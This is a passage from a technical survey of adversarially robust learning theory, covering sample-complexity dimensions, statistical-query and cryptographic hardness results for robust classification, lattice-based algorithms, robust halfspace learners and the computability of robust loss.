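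We draw the learner's choice as an arrow on the line between the two nodes, pointing to the node whose label it picks. The learner makes a robust mistake on a left-out example of a node exactly when that example has an arrow pointing away from the node. The dimension is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has, however we draw the arrows, a node with at least n/3 such mistakes. Robust learning is possible exactly when this dimension is finite. In the realizable setting, the number of examples needed is the dimension divided by α, up to logarithmic factors.

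Montasser's 2026 result implies that this dimension is at most of order v, as the 2022 paper conjectured. But the dimension is hard to work out for a given class, because the graph can have infinitely many nodes and the definition ranges over all ways of drawing the arrows.

A simpler candidate, which requires no arrows, is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has a line for each of the n examples at every node. It equals v when U(x) = {x}. The 2022 paper conjectured that, for every class and perturbation set, this n is the number of examples needed, up to factors that depend only on the accuracy and the failure probability. Hanneke and Shaeiri listed the conjecture as open in September 2026.

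## Can a robust classifier be found in reasonable time?

The sample bound for finite families and the voting learners of the previous section both rely on robust ERM, but neither result bounds the running time of robust ERM. There is good evidence that no fast method exists for some tasks. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task that a linear classifier solves easily when there is no adversary. About d samples are enough to learn it robustly, but a large family of algorithms needs exponential time to do so.

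### Learning from averages only

Hardness is difficult to prove when the data are random, because standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP concern the worst possible input. One way around this is to prove hardness only for a restricted class of algorithms, such as those in the statistical query (SQ) model, which Kearns introduced in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998). An SQ learner queries an oracle instead of receiving examples. In the version that Bubeck and colleagues use, the learner submits a function h with values between 0 and 1, and the oracle returns the average of h over D₀ and over D₁, each with an error of at most τ, the oracle's precision.

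Kearns wanted to identify algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. He proved that any class efficiently learnable from statistical queries stays efficiently learnable when labels are randomly wrong, for any error rate below one half. Nearly every class then known to be efficiently learnable turned out to be learnable from statistical queries.

The model covers logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent, since a gradient is an average over the data, but not nearest-neighbour classifiers, which depend on individual examples. A learner with real data can simulate T queries of precision τ with roughly T/τ² samples.

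Parity functions are the main exception that Kearns found. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random lists of 100 bits and τ = 0.001. Each parity function gives a difference between the average of h over the inputs it labels 1 and the average of h over all inputs. The squares of these differences sum to at most 1/4 over the non-constant parity functions. So at most 250,000 of these functions give a difference above 0.001, and the oracle can return the same answer for all the others. Each query therefore rules out at most 250,000 of about 10³⁰ candidates.

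A learner given labelled examples can solve the same problem quickly. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in 100 unknown bits, and Gaussian elimination finds the bits from slightly more than 100 examples.

### A task that is hard only against an adversary

Theorem 4.1 of Bubeck and colleagues holds for all sufficiently small positive numbers ρ and γ. It gives a family of pairs of distributions on lists of d numbers, almost all of them within a Euclidean distance of order √d from the origin, with three properties:

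- At ε = 0, a linear classifier separates the two classes, and a learner can find it in polynomial time.
- Every pair has a robust classifier at a radius of order √(1/γ), and O(d) samples are enough to learn one with an error level of 0.01.
- For every ε above ρ, an SQ algorithm needs at least 2^(dᶜ) queries to learn an (ε, 0.01)-robust classifier, where c is a positive constant. This holds even if τ is as small as 2^(−dᵇ), where b is of order γ.

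Imitating such a precise oracle would take exponentially many samples, so the lower bound holds even when the learner gets more accurate averages than any realistic dataset could supply. The theorem relies on no unproven assumptions, but it leaves the constants unspecified, so it doesn't give a number of queries for a particular dimension such as 3,072.

The radius at which a robust classifier exists can also grow with d, almost as fast as √(log d), if the oracle is somewhat less precise. Even at d = 1,000,000, √(ln d) is only about 3.7, while a typical input has length 1,000.

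### Hiding the label in a Gaussian

The construction starts with two distributions on a line that agree with the standard Gaussian on many moments (the averages of t, t², t³ and so on), but whose samples are rarely close to each other. In a small example, A takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each, and B takes the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like the Gaussian, and they first differ in the fourth moment. But every value of A is at least 0.73 away from every value of B.

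These values are roots of Hermite polynomials, a standard tool for approximating Gaussian averages. With suitable probabilities, the m roots of the m-th polynomial match the first 2m − 1 moments of the Gaussian. Bubeck and colleagues use the m-th polynomial for one class and the (m + 1)-th for the other, which keeps the two sets of values at least order 1/√m apart. They then shrink the values slightly and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/m. The moments still match, and for large m the noise is much smaller than the gaps.

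The next step hides the two distributions in d dimensions. In the simplest version, we choose a secret direction u. The component of an input along u follows A if the label is 0 and B if it is 1, and the components perpendicular to u are Gaussian. The inputs then lie in thin parallel layers, often called Gaussian pancakes, with the layers of the two classes interleaved. If we know u, we can tell an input's label from the layer it lies in.

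The layers are very hard to detect without knowing u. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.01. The lower bound depends on the correlation between the layered distributions for two directions. If the first ten moments match, this correlation is at most 0.01¹¹ = 10⁻²² of its value when the directions coincide. So, as with parity functions, each query can detect the layers for only a tiny share of the possible directions. For the rest, the oracle can answer as if both classes were the same Gaussian.

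A single direction would allow a robust radius of only order 1/√m. Bubeck and colleagues therefore hide the distributions in k secret directions at right angles to each other:

1. For almost every input, at least 90% of the k hidden components are near the values for its class.
2. Two such inputs from different classes therefore differ by order 1/√m in at least 80% of the hidden components, so the Euclidean distance between them is of order √(k/m).
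3. The lower bound survives as long as k log m is at most a small constant times m log d. If m is d raised to a power of order γ, then k/m can be of order 1/γ, which gives the radius in the theorem.

The task so far is hard even without an adversary. To make the non-robust task easy, we add one coordinate that is 0 for label 0 and ρ for label 1, so a linear classifier can determine the label from it. But a classifier that is robust at a radius of at least ρ must still be correct on almost all inputs when an adversary sets this coordinate to 0. If we fix the coordinate at 0, the classifier therefore solves the original task, for which any SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries.

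This result is for perturbations of bounded Euclidean length. A Hadamard transform, which mixes all the coordinates by adding and subtracting them, extends it to perturbations bounded in the maximum norm, with inputs spread over a region of width order √(d log d).

### Do faster algorithms escape the bound?

Bubeck and colleagues could not prove that the task is hard for algorithms outside the SQ model, but they believed it is. They argued mainly that very few problems with exponential SQ lower bounds have polynomial-time algorithms, and that all of these involve linear equations over finite fields, as parity does. Their task uses real numbers, so they wrote that a fast algorithm for it would be "a remarkable breakthrough in SQ theory".

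Later work found another kind of exception. Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, and Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, independently gave polynomial-time algorithms for finding the secret direction when the layers have no thickness. If the layers lie at whole numbers, the method works as follows:

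1. Draw d + 1 inputs. Since they have only d coordinates, some combination c₁x₁ + … + c_{d+1}x_{d+1} equals zero, with coefficients that we can compute.
2. The component of each xᵢ along u is an unknown whole number nᵢ, so c₁n₁ + … + c_{d+1}n_{d+1} is also zero.
3. The LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding short vectors in a lattice, recovers the numbers nᵢ up to a common factor.
4. The linear equations u·xᵢ = nᵢ then determine u, up to its sign.

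At the time, this did not contradict any SQ lower bound, because the known proofs required layers with some thickness. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, 2024) removed that requirement by showing that matching moments are enough for SQ hardness. Layers without thickness can match many moments, so they now provide a real-valued problem that is hard in the SQ model but easy for LLL, which makes the argument about finite fields out of date.

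The algorithms of Diakonikolas and Kane and of Zadik and colleagues do not solve the task in Theorem 4.1, because its layers are too thick. The first can handle unequally spaced layers, but only noise that is exponentially small in d. At d = 100, that means something like 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. Bubeck and colleagues' layers are 1/m thick, where m is a small power of d, so even m = 100 gives 0.01. Zadik and colleagues say that their algorithm fails at such noise levels, as Gaussian elimination does for parity functions when some labels are wrong.

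There is also direct evidence that thick layers are hard to find. In *Continuous LWE*, Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) studied nearly the same distribution, with layers equally spaced instead of at Hermite roots. They proved that an efficient algorithm for distinguishing this distribution from a plain Gaussian would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating certain lattice problems in the worst case. Cryptographers believe that no such quantum algorithm exists, and base encryption schemes on that belief. The proof extends to several hidden directions, which brings the distance between layers up to about 1.

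Continuous LWE is named after learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret list of numbers from noisy linear equations modulo a whole number. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) linked the two problems directly. The quantum step is also no longer essential, since *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025) notes that Continuous LWE is hard if a standard lattice problem is hard for ordinary computers. None of these proofs covers the exact distribution in Theorem 4.1, but the equal spacing seems a minor difference and, if anything, gives an algorithm more structure to exploit.

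### Hardness from cryptography

The follow-up by Bubeck and colleagues replaced the SQ model with a cryptographic assumption, which rules out every polynomial-time learner. The paper uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string.

Suppose a generator turns 500 random bits into 1,000, D₁ consists of its outputs, and D₀ is uniform on all strings of 1,000 bits. The generator has at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs, and fewer than one string in a billion lies within 100 flips of any of them. A classifier that labels strings within 50 flips of an output as 1 and all others as 0 therefore withstands 50 flips on both classes, with a tiny error. But no efficient algorithm can compute it, or even do noticeably better than chance on unaltered strings. Bubeck and colleagues pointed out that their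 original list of four possibilities omitted this one, and that the first should have been that no *efficiently computable* robust classifier exists.

To construct a task whose difficulty lies in learning, they used the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which depends on the product N of two secret primes. It repeatedly takes square roots modulo N and outputs whether each result is odd or even. Anyone who knows the primes can recognise its outputs, but doing so without them would break the quadratic residuosity assumption, which says that no efficient algorithm can tell squares modulo N from certain non-squares. This assumption applies only to ordinary computers, because a large quantum computer could factor N. Adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes the task easy at ε = 0, but it stays hard at any fixed positive radius.

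Degwekar and colleagues found a weakness in this construction. The primes help us recognise exact outputs, but after an adversary flips some bits, the obvious method is to try undoing every combination of flips. There are about 166 million ways to flip 3 bits in a 1,000-bit string, and 2.6 × 10²³ ways to flip 10. So the robust classifier is efficient only against a constant number of flips, and whether a better one exists is an open problem in number theory.

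They repaired the construction with error-correcting codes, which remove the flips before the classifier uses its secret key. This version needs only a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Nearly all of cryptography depends on such functions existing. A second construction assumes that either learning parity functions from noisy labels or learning with errors (LWE) is hard. In the resulting classification task, a learner can efficiently generate new labelled examples of both classes but cannot classify them robustly.

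Gourdeau and colleagues gave the simplest reduction. It starts from any class on lists of d bits that is hard to PAC learn, repeats every bit 2k + 1 times, and adds the correct label at the end. With k = 1, the input 101 with label 1 becomes 111 000 111 1. An ordinary learner can read the label from the last bit. An adversary with k flips can change that bit, but cannot change the majority in any block. So if an efficient learner withstands k flips, we can encode examples of the original class this way, run the learner on them, and classify new inputs by encoding them with an arbitrary last bit. That would be an efficient PAC learner for the original class, which we assumed does not exist. The argument works for both the corrupted-instance and the error-region loss.

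| Result | Assumption | Learners ruled out | What an efficient robust classifier withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues, Theorem 4.1 | None | SQ algorithms | Euclidean changes of order √(1/γ) |
| Bubeck and colleagues, follow-up | Quadratic residuosity | Polynomial-time | A constant number of flips |
| Degwekar and colleagues, first task | One-way functions exist | Polynomial-time | m/8 flips in m bits |
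| Degwekar and colleagues, second task | Noisy parity or LWE is hard | Polynomial-time | Order √m flips in m bits |
| Gourdeau and colleagues | Some class is hard to PAC learn | Polynomial-time | k flips in (2k + 1)d + 1 bits, if the original concept is easy to compute |

The assumption in the last row is the weakest cryptographic one, since the existence of one-way functions implies that some classes are hard to PAC learn, and researchers believe the converse is false.

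### How much do artificial tasks tell us?

The reduction of Gourdeau and colleagues also shows that we can separate ordinary from robust learning by taking any hard problem and attaching the answer in a form that an adversary can erase. Theorem 4.1 and its follow-up use the same method. In these tasks, robust learning is as hard as ordinary learning would be without the attached answer. The results prove that intractable computation, the third of the four explanations, is possible. Whether it applies to photographs depends on whether they combine fragile clues to the label with a problem that is otherwise intractable, and nobody has shown that they do. Bubeck and colleagues called hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis.

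Degwekar and colleagues proved, as a converse, that any task with an efficient robust classifier yields a one-way function if learning such a classifier is hard. If the task also has certain natural properties, it yields a weak form of public-key encryption. They would find it very surprising if ordinary image classification yielded either, so they suggest that an undiscovered fast learner may exist for natural tasks.

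This is a plausible guess rather than strong evidence. The definition of a hard task requires one efficient adversary that defeats every efficient learner. Image classification could be hard in a weaker sense, where each classifier requires a different attack, and the converse would then not apply to it.

### Efficient robust learning of halfspaces

Efficient robust learners are known for some standard classes. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, studied linear classifiers, also called halfspaces, in the agnostic setting, where the labels can be arbitrary. The input distribution must be log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for a Gaussian or the uniform distribution on a cube. The distribution must also have mean 0, variance 1 in every direction, and tails that fall off at least about as fast as a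 Gaussian's.

With high probability, the learner outputs a classifier with two guarantees at once:

- Its ordinary error is at most opt + O(α), where opt is the ordinary error of the best halfspace.
- Its prediction-change risk at a Euclidean radius ε is O(ε + α).

The robust error is at most the sum of the two, so it is at most opt + O(ε + α). The term of order ε is expected because a halfspace has a prediction-change risk of up to order ε on such inputs. For Gaussian inputs and a boundary through the origin, this risk is about 0.8ε when ε is small.

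The usual agnostic learner for halfspaces fits a polynomial to the labels and then applies a cutoff, and nothing in this method ensures robustness. For example, take the classifier that outputs the sign of the product of 100 Gaussian coordinates. Changing one coordinate by 0.01 is enough to flip its answer on about 55% of inputs, because that is how often at least one coordinate is within 0.01 of zero. Lange and Vasilyan change the method in three ways:

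1. They fit the polynomial under constraints that limit how often random noise changes the answer.
2. They divide the inputs into four regions and use a different cutoff in each, chosen so that the error and the sensitivity to noise are low together.
3. They smooth the result by estimating how often random noise around an input flips the answer, and changing the answer if it flips too often.

Both the running time and the number of samples are about d raised to a power of order 1/α², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is polynomial in d for any fixed α, but at α = 0.1 the power is of order 100, which is impractical. But the best known agnostic learner without robustness is just as slow, and an SQ lower bound nearly matches its running time, so robustness adds almost nothing to the running time here. Theorem 4.1 does not conflict with this, because its layered inputs are far from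 log-concave.

The classifier's form also lets a user efficiently verify, for most inputs, that no change within ε alters the answer, without trusting whoever trained the classifier. This assumes P = BPP, the conjecture that randomness never makes an algorithm substantially faster.

Earlier robust learners for halfspaces were proper, but slower in this setting. Lange and Vasilyan note that the algorithms of Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi take time exponential in √d when scaled to inputs of length √d. In 2019 the same three researchers also gave a nearly matching lower bound for proper learners, but it assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI released a machine-checked proof, found by its AI, in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. The lower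 bound is therefore no longer supported. The results in the table above do not use the hypothesis.

### Can a program evaluate the robust loss at all?

Robust ERM requires checking whether a classifier is wrong anywhere in U(x). For digital images, this search is finite, but if each of 3,072 pixel values can change by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images to check. When U(x) is infinite, a program that checks points one by one will eventually find a mistake if there is one, but it may never be able to confirm that there is none.

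Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, asked what remains learnable if the learner and its classifiers must be programs that always finish, however long they take. They assumed that a program can decide whether a given point belongs to U(x). Even under this assumption, a class can be learnable by a program when there is no adversary, and robustly learnable when the learner need not be a program, but not robustly learnable by any program.

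One example uses whole numbers as inputs. Each classifier in the class outputs 1 on at most two even numbers and outputs the same value, c, on all odd numbers. An adversary can change the even number 2i into the odd number 2j + 1 if the i-th computer program, run on its own number, halts within j steps. Suppose the inputs are 2i with label 1 and 2k with label 0, and at most one of the programs i and k halts. If program i halts, c must be 1, and if program k halts, c must be 0. A proper learner would therefore have to work out which program halts, and no algorithm can always do that.

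An improper learner can succeed on this example. On the input 2j + 1, its classifier runs program i for j steps and answers 1 if the program halts within those steps, and 0 otherwise. This classifier is correct at every point the adversary can reach. In the agnostic setting, though, the paper gives a different class for which improper learners also fail.

Being able to compute the robust loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to learn a class robustly. In one of the paper's examples, no program can evaluate the loss for every classifier in the class, but a program can do so for a smaller set of classifiers that always includes one of the best, so robust ERM on the smaller set learns the class. In another example, a program can evaluate the loss of every classifier at every input, but no program can decide whether some member of the class fits a given sample robustly. Gourdeau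 and colleagues proved that no program is a proper agnostic robust learner for that class.
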